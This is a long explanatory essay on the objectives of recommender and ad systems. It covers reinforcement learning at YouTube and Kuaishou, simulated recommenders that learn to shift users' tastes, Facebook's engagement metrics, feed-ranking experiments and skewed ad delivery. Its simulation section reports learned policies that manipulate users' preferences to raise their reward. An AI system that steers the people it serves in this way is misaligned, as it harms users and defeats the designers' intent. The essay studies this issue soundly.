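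That correction limits how well the system can account for a recommendation's later effects. Suppose the new recommender is twice as likely as the old one to make each of three successive recommendations in a log. A full correction would multiply the sequence's weight by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and over longer sequences such products become extremely unstable. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the YouTube method keeps only the factor for the current recommendation, which here is 2. The system therefore gives a video credit for later rewards, but estimates those rewards partly as if the old recommenders were still making the later choices.

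*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that correcting for showing several videos at once raised viewing time by 0.85% in a live test of YouTube's recommender. Rawat cautions against adding up the results for different parts of the system, because YouTube tested them separately. The figure also doesn't measure how much YouTube gained from looking ahead.

Kuaishou's system has a more explicit long-run objective. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, wanted people to return to the app sooner. They could measure the time between visits, but couldn't say how much any single video had contributed to it. They therefore had the software choose the weights in the ranking score and left the choice of videos to the score. The sequence is as follows:

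1. A user opens the app or asks for more videos.
2. Prediction models score each candidate for eight reactions, including watch time, likes, comments and visits to the creator's page.
3. The learned policy looks at the user's profile and recent behaviour and sets a weight between 0 and 4 for each reaction.
4. The software adds up the weighted scores and shows the six videos with the highest totals.
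5. When the user next opens the app, the system records how long they were away and uses this time in training.

The objective is to minimise the total time away from the app over all later sessions, with a discount factor of 0.95 per session. An absence 14 sessions from now counts about half as much as the next one. The weights on all future absences add up to 20 times the weight on the next, so for somebody who opens the app three times a day, the system optimises over about a week. It also gets a more immediate reward for watch time and interactions, partly because time away is a delayed and noisy signal.

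Kuaishou compared this system with a common automated search for good ranking weights, using two randomly chosen groups of users. After about 100 days, the reinforcement learning group opened the app 0.45% more often, had 0.2% more daily users, and had 0.053% higher next-day retention. These differences are small, but *KuaiFormer* reports that the app has 400 million daily users, and 0.2% of that is 800,000 people a day.

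The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply until about day 100. Cai and colleagues attribute the growth to continued training, but a gradual change in people's habits could produce a similar curve, and the measurements can't separate the two explanations. Cai and colleagues also describe retention as a reflection of satisfaction, but a person may return sooner because they enjoyed the videos or because they got into the habit of checking the app.

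More recent systems don't necessarily look further ahead. Matveev and colleagues argue that two deployed recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to match the scores of an existing ranking model rather than optimise long-term reward. If so, they look only as far ahead as that ranking model does. A firm's use of reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that its recommender plans.

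Matveev and colleagues trained a music recommender on the rewards from a whole listening session. A like counts 1 and listening to a track counts up to 0.1. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ of 0.9 per track, so the total weight is equivalent to about ten tracks at full weight. The software also simulates how a user would respond to different continuations of the session and picks the recommendation with the highest predicted total reward. It resembles the planner in the X/Y example more closely than the other systems do, because it compares possible futures when it chooses. However, they tested it only on recorded data, and the evidence that it improved later rewards came from the simulation's own predictions.

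### Simulated users whose tastes change

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) tests whether a recommender can learn to shift its users' preferences. In a simulation of a simple media service, where users' tastes depended on what they had seen, a standard Q-learning algorithm learned a policy that changed those tastes and exploited the change. The result shows that an ordinary algorithm can find such a strategy when one is available. But Evans and Kasirzadeh chose how the simulated users would respond, so the result doesn't show how easily real people's tastes change or whether a system could detect the change in noisy data.

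Carroll and colleagues propose a way to keep capable recommenders from causing unwanted shifts in people's preferences without making the systems myopic. They use past interactions to model how preferences change, then estimate how a new recommender would affect them before deployment. The designers define a range of shifts they consider safe and penalise the recommender for causing shifts outside it. Their recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour, such as making users more predictable, while still getting engagement. The method depends on an accurate model of preferences, and somebody still has to decide which changes people would object to, since some, such as learning to like opera through a music app, may be welcome.

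Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, simulated a small society whose members play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network and tend to copy neighbours who score well. Members unhappy with a defecting neighbour can ask the recommender for a new one. Carvalho measured engagement by the number of these requests and the good of society by the final share of cooperators. Satisfied members make no requests, so a recommender can get more engagement by keeping defectors around.

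Recommenders trained to maximise requests usually left few cooperators, except in a society of 30, where about half the members ended up cooperating. Carvalho then replaced the trained recommenders with fixed rules and let 1,000 members copy their neighbours' choice of recommender. The share of members using the engagement rule fell from 10% to 7.5%, while the share using a rule that recommended cooperators rose from 10% to 57%.

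This fits the benefit view's claim that people leave services that don't serve them, but leaving is easy in the model because members can see which neighbours are doing well and copy their recommender. Somebody on a video app can't easily see how her life would go with a different feed. Carvalho also suggests that a recommender trained under competition might treat people well until most of them had adopted it, then exploit them.

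All of the evidence here for systems learning to change people's tastes comes from simulations. The reported results of the live experiments at YouTube and Kuaishou cover viewing, visits and retention, not preferences. None of these studies shows a deployed recommender shifting people's preferences to score better, but they don't rule it out, since the live experiments weren't designed to detect it.

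### The firm view's reply

Supporters of the firm view can accept the test and still argue that, under it, the objective belongs to the firm. Kenton and colleagues don't generally count a finished policy as an agent. The policy passes the test only together with the process that creates it. At a platform, that process includes the people who choose the reward and the discount factor and decide which version to launch. Narayanan observes that the software's predictions about individuals are poor, which also makes it doubtful that the software could plan a change in anyone's taste.

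Kuaishou's simulations suggest that a firm could give up most of the planning and lengthen users' absences by only 2%. When Cai and colleagues trained a basic version of their system to consider only the next absence, the simulated users stayed away for 2.001 days on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, which also gives weight to later absences, the average fell to 1.961 days. Kuaishou's managers might still consider 2% a large difference, since the company treats a gain of 0.01% in live retention as significant.

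The reply is less convincing about who sets the weights. One premise of the firm view was that people choose them and can reverse a ranking by changing one. At Kuaishou, software chooses eight weights for each request. People still chose retention as the goal, but they no longer decide how much a comment counts relative to a like.

Examining each part of a system separately can also mislead an analyst about what the whole system does. Kuaishou's software has an *actor*, which sets the weights, and a *critic*, which estimates the resulting rewards. Kenton and colleagues analyse a simplified system of this type. The actor's only objective is to act on the critic's estimates, and the critic's only objective is to make those estimates accurate. An analyst who treated the critic as the only agent would conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence the reward, although the two parts together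 plainly are.

They find a similar problem with an earlier proposal for preventing manipulation, which was to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for actual clicks. Engineers commonly build such models from records of how people reacted to past recommendations, so the model and the recommender trained on it both depend on how those recommendations influenced people. The recommender might therefore still steer people, even though it is never rewarded for an actual click.

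In the launch-test example, the managers see totals of 1.0 and 1.2 and keep the version with the higher total. They are responsible for choosing the metric and the length of the test, but none of them decided to change anyone's taste, and they may never find out that version B changed it. The firm view is right that people could have chosen differently, though the metric view is also right that choosing the metric can be enough to produce steering nobody intended.

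### What evidence would decide it

A platform could test for steering by training two recommenders that differ only in their discount factor, γ, set to 0 in one and 0.95 in the other. It would randomly assign users to them for several months, then give everyone the same feed, including some randomly chosen items, and compare what people picked. If the groups' choices differed, at least one recommender had changed people's tastes.

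This wouldn't show that the system changed people's tastes in order to score better, because a recommender that looks ahead might show different videos to prevent boredom and change tastes as a side effect. To test for this, the platform could train a third recommender with γ at 0.95 but estimate later rewards as if people kept their original tastes, perhaps using a preference model of the kind Carroll and colleagues propose. If this version stopped showing the videos that had changed people's tastes, the original had been showing them partly for that effect. If it kept showing them, the change was probably incidental, which would support Freitas-Groff's doubts about Russell's claim.

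A firm could run a simpler check at the end of a launch test by moving users of the winning version back to the old one for a while. In the X/Y example, people who had seen Y under version B would earn 0.8 in their next session under version A, while people who had used A throughout would earn 0.5. If the winning version had only matched people better with what they already wanted, moving them back should remove most of its advantage. A lasting difference would mean that the users had changed, though the firm would still need to find out whether they had acquired a new taste or only a habit of opening the app. Either experiment would probably need a platform's cooperation, because a study with a few thousand volunteers could not detect an effect as small as Kuaishou's 0.053% gain in next-day retention.

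## What engagement objectives did to users and public debate

A recommender can harm people without steering them. If angry posts get the most clicks, a myopic ranker will show angry posts, and readers may end up angrier although the system wasn't optimizing for that. Critics of engagement ranking say it shows people things they don't value and changes what they believe or how they feel. They also blame the objective, and this claim matters most for the metric view. If angry posts fill a feed because people follow angry accounts, or because a bitter election is under way, a different objective might not help much.

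Testing whether the engagement objective is responsible for harm requires changing what the software ranks by while keeping the users, the service and the supply of posts the same. Most available experiments change something else, such as whether the feed is ranked at all.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented change of objective began in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He said research had shown that passively watching videos and other media was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook.

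*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents, describes another motive, which was that staff feared users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff never fully worked out why.

Facebook called its new metric *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted these points depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Facebook organised the feed to encourage as much of this interaction as possible.

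That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the results. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things white people supposedly tend to say, which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, the comments alone were worth as much as 480,000 likes. Many came from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Posts about self-care and animals had trouble reaching a wide audience, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

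Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own researchers reached similar conclusions. They found that publishers and political parties were changing their posts to provoke outrage, and that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Many users they surveyed that summer felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change.

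Some of Zuckerberg's promises came true. Time on Facebook fell, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. In tests in August 2018, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

One part of the formula, downstream MSI, promoted a post if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it. Early tests showed that reducing this factor for civic and health information helped limit false content, and Facebook made that reduction in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but a manager recorded a condition in a memo: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The firm view explains this decision well, since staff had found a fix and an executive decided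 how much engagement to give up for it.

Changes in how Facebook weighted emoji reactions give more direct evidence about the formula. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that the company gave each reaction five times the weight of a like in 2017. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality political news. In September 2020, Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then got less misinformation and graphic violence but were just as active.

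Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the Post's emphasis on anger, because the extra weight applied to all five new emoji. Anger was also the least used, with 429 million clicks a week. At five points each, those clicks came to about 2.1 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes and 55 billion from "love". That small share could still affect what people saw, because angry reactions clustered on particular posts.

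Removing the angry weight comes closer to testing the objective than most experiments do, because Facebook changed one number in the formula while the service otherwise stayed much the same. However, the change was part of a wider adjustment of weights, and Merrill and Oremus do not report the size of the reduction or how Facebook measured it.

The formula also weakened Facebook's attempts to limit harmful posts. The average post scored a few hundred, but some could reach a billion. When the company judged a post harmful, it might halve the score, which still left the highest-scoring harmful posts at the top of people's feeds.

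Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, responded to the Journal, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He pointed to research showing that certain partisan divisions grew for decades before Facebook existed. According to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company also said that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative.

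The long-term trend is a good reason not to blame Facebook for polarisation as a whole. But the company's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the formula helped angry posts succeed, and Stone's answer doesn't address it. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, came closer when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage.

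### Whether people value what the feed selects

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that asked 806 Twitter users about individual tweets, whereas Facebook's surveys asked people about their feeds in general. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

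The results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.1 SD moves an answer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 SD |
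| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 SD |

Users slightly preferred the tweets selected by engagement ranking overall, but they valued the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the service, but users said the tweets they got were hardly any better.

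Milli and colleagues also reordered the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see and kept the top ten. This tests the objective more closely because the criterion changes while the users and the pool of about 20 tweets stay the same. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A platform that followed people's stated wishes more closely might show them less from the other side.

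The pool of tweets was small, and Twitter had chosen half of it for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they rated the tweets in a survey rather than while scrolling.

Behaviour can still indicate value if a platform interprets it carefully. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, assumed that Twitter users didn't value tweets on which they clicked "See less often", and used this to estimate how strongly other behaviour suggests that someone values a tweet. A retweet was stronger evidence than a reply, and a reply was stronger than a click. People sometimes reply in anger, as many of BuzzFeed's commenters had, which is one reason to discount replies. Facebook, however,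 gave a significant comment the same 30 points as a significant reshare.

### How a well-meaning platform can misread its users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who regrets eating a whole bowl of potato chips, and a host who assumes she enjoyed them and refills the bowl.

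In the model, a user looks at one item after another. Her impulsive side reacts to the current item, and her considered side thinks about whether staying is worthwhile. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered side's preferences as what she really wants. Let v be the average value of an item while her considered side is interested, and W the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, there is a chance q that her considered side is still interested. There is also a chance p that the item triggers an impulse to see the next one, which they call its *moreishness*. Her visit then goes as follows:

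1. Her considered interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each.
2. When that interest ends, she would like to leave, but her impulses keep her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses W on each.
3. The expected length of her session is therefore 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items.
4. Her expected net value is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p). If this would be negative, she doesn't visit at all.

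The following invented versions of a video service all have v = 2 and W = 1:

| Version | q | p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Videos that stay interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish videos | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Even more moreish videos | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 (a visit would give −4) |

A launch test that measured session length would give the middle two versions the same result, although one is worth nine times as much to the user. If the platform kept making its videos more moreish, sessions would get longer until the user suddenly quit. Some heavy users do quit social media abruptly, and a platform that assumed long sessions meant satisfaction would have trouble explaining why.

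Content that appeals to impulses can also be more enjoyable, so moreishness isn't always bad. If v rose with p, so that v = 2 + p, the user's net value would increase from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55. It would then fall to zero at about p = 0.9, where her sessions would be longest.

The model weakens the firm view's explanation that harm comes from managers who put revenue first, because a public broadcaster or charity that judged its service by session length could make the same mistake. The model also assumes that the considered side is right about what the user wants, which is debatable in cases like the documentary and the sitcom on Netflix. Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate p for any real service, so they show how engagement can mislead a platform but not how often it does.

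The model clarifies Masnick's example of an Instagram feed that shows only drying paint. Autoplay would do little harm there because p, the moreishness of the videos, would be close to zero. With more moreish videos, autoplay could keep people watching long after they wanted to stop.

### Switching the ranking off and on

During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta on an experiment that replaced some users' ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the switch lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Guess and colleagues measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

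*Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two related experiments from the same election, one that reduced exposure to like-minded sources and another that reduced exposure to reshares. Neither reduced polarised opinions. The reshare result doesn't fit easily with the claim in Facebook's internal memos that reshares made angry voices louder. But it doesn't contradict the memos' finding about misinformation, because false posts can spread without making people more polarised.

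Facebook had also changed its ranking by then. It removed the angry reaction from the formula in September 2020, shortly before the election. Merrill and Oremus report that it reinstated emergency safety measures after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. If the ranked feed was milder than usual during the experiment, switching it off would have had less effect. Gauthier and colleagues warn more generally that platforms can change their algorithms during a study without the researchers knowing. The 2020 results are therefore weak evidence about the formula Facebook introduced in 2018.

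Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm off and of switching it on.

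| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD, not significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | No significant effect |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Well-being | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off did not shift opinions back.

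The accounts that people followed may explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organisations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feed too. If the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed, switching it off for a few weeks would not undo that, which could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect. The same influence would affect Milli and colleagues' comparison, since their chronological feed came from accounts that users may have found through the algorithm.

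Other explanations are possible because people had chosen their original feeds, and those who preferred the chronological one were on average older, more educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but couldn't rule out differences in personality.

They also couldn't establish that the engagement objective caused the change in opinion. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, but they were also more likely to be conservative, and a company might favour one side for reasons other than engagement. An earlier study found that the algorithm already prioritised right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, well before Elon Musk bought the company. Musk's preferences are therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, but this doesn't show that the engagement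 objective is.

Even the effect on engagement may depend on when researchers measure it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch from X's ranked feed to a chronological one and found that the chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of the months. A seven-week experiment could easily miss this variation.

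### Changing which posts come first

Researchers can also rearrange a feed after the platform has ranked it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X with a browser extension during the 2024 US election campaign. They used a language model to check political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence, and marked posts with at least four.

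The experiment lasted ten days, and the first three were an unaltered baseline. The extension then moved the marked posts down for some participants and inserted more of them for others, while a control group for each kept its usual feed. The 1,256 people who completed the study rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party before and after, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, ratings were 2.1 degrees warmer among participants who saw fewer hostile posts (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) and 2.5 degrees colder among those who saw more.

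While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, though the difference had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant changes in time spent, reposts or likes.

These results show that hostile posts affect readers, but the researchers varied the content, not the engagement objective. In a further analysis, they found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that is generally true, engagement ranking would show people more hostility mainly because it shows them more politics. Milli and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, because even among political tweets, those that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger (+0.75 SD) and more hostility to the reader's opponents than those in the chronological feed.

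Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, came closer to replacing the objective. From September 2024 to February 2025, they changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people in the final sample. They randomly assigned each participant to the platform's usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

- One moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
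- Another did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model predicted both sides would value.
- The last added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources.

Taken together, these rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by about 0.03 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly more negative experiences on social media. The rankings had no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

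Both teams compare their results with the long-term rise in US polarisation. Stray and colleagues put that rise at 0.6 degrees a year, so a reduction of 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of it. This comparison makes a change of 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale sound larger than it is. It would also be misleading if people's feelings went back to normal once they removed the extension, which neither experiment tested.

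Stray and colleagues specified ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. With ten tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce an average of 0.5 significant results, so the three are probably not all accidental. But their extension worked mainly with the first 30 to 50 posts that each platform had already chosen, so the platforms' engagement objectives still determined much of what participants saw.

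### Overuse and well-being

The strongest evidence that social media makes people less happy comes from experiments that get people to stop using it. According to Kleinberg and colleagues' summary of these experiments, people who stop are no less happy, and some are happier. This fits their model, in which a person can spend a long time on a service and get very little from it.

According to Gauthier and colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. Deactivation during the 2020 election lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, though this result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

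Someone who deactivates Facebook gives up messages from friends, event invitations and news as well as the ranked feed. The benefit of deactivating might come from sleeping more or avoiding political arguments, and a chronological feed could also keep people up or draw them into arguments. Experiments that changed only the feed give little evidence that ranking harms well-being. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found such an effect, even though the Stray study lasted six months.

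These results don't rule out overuse. In the model, a user whose feed becomes less moreish might save only a few minutes a day, and a general survey of life satisfaction would probably not detect the benefit. The experiments also measured average effects among adults, so they could have missed serious harm to a small group, and their results don't apply to children and teenagers. A better test of overuse would be to ask people in advance how long they want to spend on a service, then randomly vary the ranking objective and measure how far they exceed that time under each one.

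### YouTube and extremism

Studies described by Milli and colleagues found that YouTube users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other websites. Many people had suspected the recommender of leading viewers down a "rabbit hole" from ordinary videos to increasingly extreme ones. One of the studies, by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, linked watching extreme channels to existing resentment. Gauthier and colleagues also describe research on YouTube's algorithm as finding little evidence of filter bubbles.

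Whether YouTube's recommender appears to lead people to extreme videos can depend on how researchers study it. Some use an automated account that always follows the recommendations. This shows what the software offers, but few people accept every suggestion. Records of real viewers show how people arrive at a video, but not what they would have watched if YouTube had recommended something else. To measure the recommender's effect, researchers need to compare what people watched with an estimate of what they would have watched without it.

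Links from other websites are fairly good evidence that the recommender wasn't responsible for a visit, but subscriptions are weaker evidence. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that people followed conservative activists after the algorithm showed them such content. If YouTube works similarly, a viewer might subscribe to a channel because YouTube recommended it months earlier, and each later visit would look like the viewer's own choice. The available studies make a widespread rabbit hole unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about how people first found the channels.

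### How much the objective explains

Each feed experiment changed what some users saw while most others kept their usual feeds. Politicians and publishers therefore had no reason to write differently. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, they might write differently, as the Polish party said it had in 2018. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them. The true effect of an engagement objective could therefore be much larger than the experiments suggest.

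The evidence for this wider effect is much less rigorous and comes mostly from political parties and publishers, who may find it convenient to blame Facebook for their own choices. Comparisons over time have problems too. Hagey and Horwitz cite research showing that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier under any ranking formula.

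A platform could separate these effects by changing its objective for whole countries or language groups, chosen at random, and following what people post as well as what they see. Apart from Facebook's research on its own changes to the formula, the studies so far vary the objective only in part, or not at all:

| Claimed harm | Best evidence | Size | Did the ranking objective vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
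| Feeds show people posts they don't value | Milli and colleagues, 806 Twitter users | Slightly more valued overall (+0.06 SD); political tweets less valued (−0.18 SD) | Partly: engagement ranking against newest first |
| Ranking spreads misinformation | Facebook's internal research on removing the angry weight, in Merrill and Oremus | Less misinformation; no figure given | Yes, though other weights changed too |
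| Politicians and publishers become more negative | Facebook's internal research, in Hagey and Horwitz | One party's estimate: from 50% to 80% negative posts | Yes, but with no control group |
| Ranking increases hostility between parties | Stray and colleagues, 9,386 users over six months | Alternative rankings narrowed the gap by 1.5 degrees out of 100 | Partly: the platforms still chose most of the posts |
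| Ranking changes political opinions | Gauthier and colleagues, 4,965 X users over seven weeks | +0.12 SD when switched on; no significant effect when switched off | Partly: the whole algorithm varied |
| Ranking reduces well-being | Gauthier and colleagues; Stray and colleagues | No effect found | Partly |
| People use social media more than they want to | The model by Kleinberg and colleagues and the deactivation experiments they cite | Some people are happier without it; the model gives no estimate for real services | No: people gave up the whole service |
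| YouTube leads people to extremism | Studies of viewing that Milli and colleagues cite | Viewers often arrive by subscriptions and outside links | No |

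## What conversion objectives did to people shown the ads

Advertisers choose the conversion they want and pay for the ads, but the people who see the ads have no say in the goal. Suppose an employer advertises a warehouse job and values a click at $1. The software predicts that 1.2% of men and 1% of women who see the ad will click, so it bids 1.2 cents to show the ad to a man and 1 cent to show it to a woman. If the highest competing bid is 1.1 cents for everyone, all of the men see the ad and none of the women do, even though 10 in every 1,000 women would have clicked.

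Real prices vary from person to person, so the result is usually less lopsided. But the objective doesn't count the women who would have wanted the job. The software also collects few records of how women respond, so if its estimate for them is too low, it may be slow to correct it.

A conversion objective doesn't distinguish a satisfied customer from a deceived one. If someone pays for shoes that never arrive, the shop's checkout code still reports a purchase, and the ad software looks for more people like the buyer.

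### Who saw the job and housing ads

Early critics of discrimination in online advertising focused on targeting. In 2016, ProPublica reporters bought Facebook housing ads that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested whether Facebook's software could produce a skewed audience even when the advertiser hadn't asked for one. They ran job ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. The ads differed only in their content and the page they linked to.

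Facebook reported the sex of the people who saw each ad but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then infer viewers' race from where Facebook had shown the ad.

Researchers advertised eleven kinds of job for 24 hours, with five different pictures for each. The audience for lumber job ads was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for janitor job ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for ads for taxi jobs. The audiences for housing ads ranged from about 51% to over 72% Black, depending on the property, with little difference by sex. These figures describe the researchers' own ads, not job and housing ads in general.

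Competition from other advertisers can skew an ad's audience regardless of the ad's content. When Ali and colleagues ran one ad with budgets from $1 to $50 a day, the audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest, probably because women cost more to reach. But the job ads all had the same budget and faced the same competition, so competition can't explain the differences between their audiences.

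Facebook's predictions are a better explanation. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours. The proportions of men and women shown each ad reversed within an hour, although their click rates hadn't changed significantly. The researchers also made pictures 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. Among all US users, the audience was about 58% men for hidden pictures chosen to appeal to men and about 44% men for those chosen to appeal to women. People couldn't have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

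The job and housing ads were optimized for clicks, which come one step before a conversion. The ads with transparent pictures were optimized only for reach, but their audiences were skewed too. The auction used Facebook's own estimate of an ad's relevance as well as the bid, so an employer who chose a different goal would not necessarily have reached a balanced audience.

A skewed audience is sometimes harmless. An ad for a list of country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, compared with 13% for a hip-hop list, and few people would object. Job ads are different because people who never see one lose a chance to apply without knowing it.

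### The housing settlement

In June 2022, the US Justice Department settled a housing discrimination case against Meta. The company paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also stopped using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing ads and agreed to change how it delivered them. The Justice Department later announced that Meta had built the new software, called the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works:

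1. Meta takes everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and calculates what share of all ad impressions each group received over the last 30 days. This is the baseline.
2. Once the ad is running, the system measures each group's share of that ad's impressions.
3. It adds up the differences between these shares and the baseline, ignoring signs, and halves the total to get the *variance*. If men received 40% of the impressions and women 60%, against a baseline of 50% each, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%.
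4. The system raises or lowers bids with a multiplier to bring the shares closer to the baseline. It does not receive each person's sex or race, but uses a summary of the user and the latest variance.

In the warehouse example, a multiplier of 1.2 would raise the offer for showing the ad to a woman to 1.2 cents, enough to win. The software still optimizes for clicks, but under a constraint. The settlement requires Meta to keep the variance by sex within 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions. For race, which Meta estimates from surnames and postal codes, the requirement covers 81% of those ads.

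Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads, declaring one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. The ads were actually for other things, such as golf and a hair product, because Meta's rules don't allow undeclared housing ads. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was always above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline from the ads that used the system, so those ads may look somewhat closer to the baseline than they were.

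Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it had much less effect. The audience for the hair product ad was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% when the ad was declared as housing, and 55–60% when it was declared as a job or credit ad.

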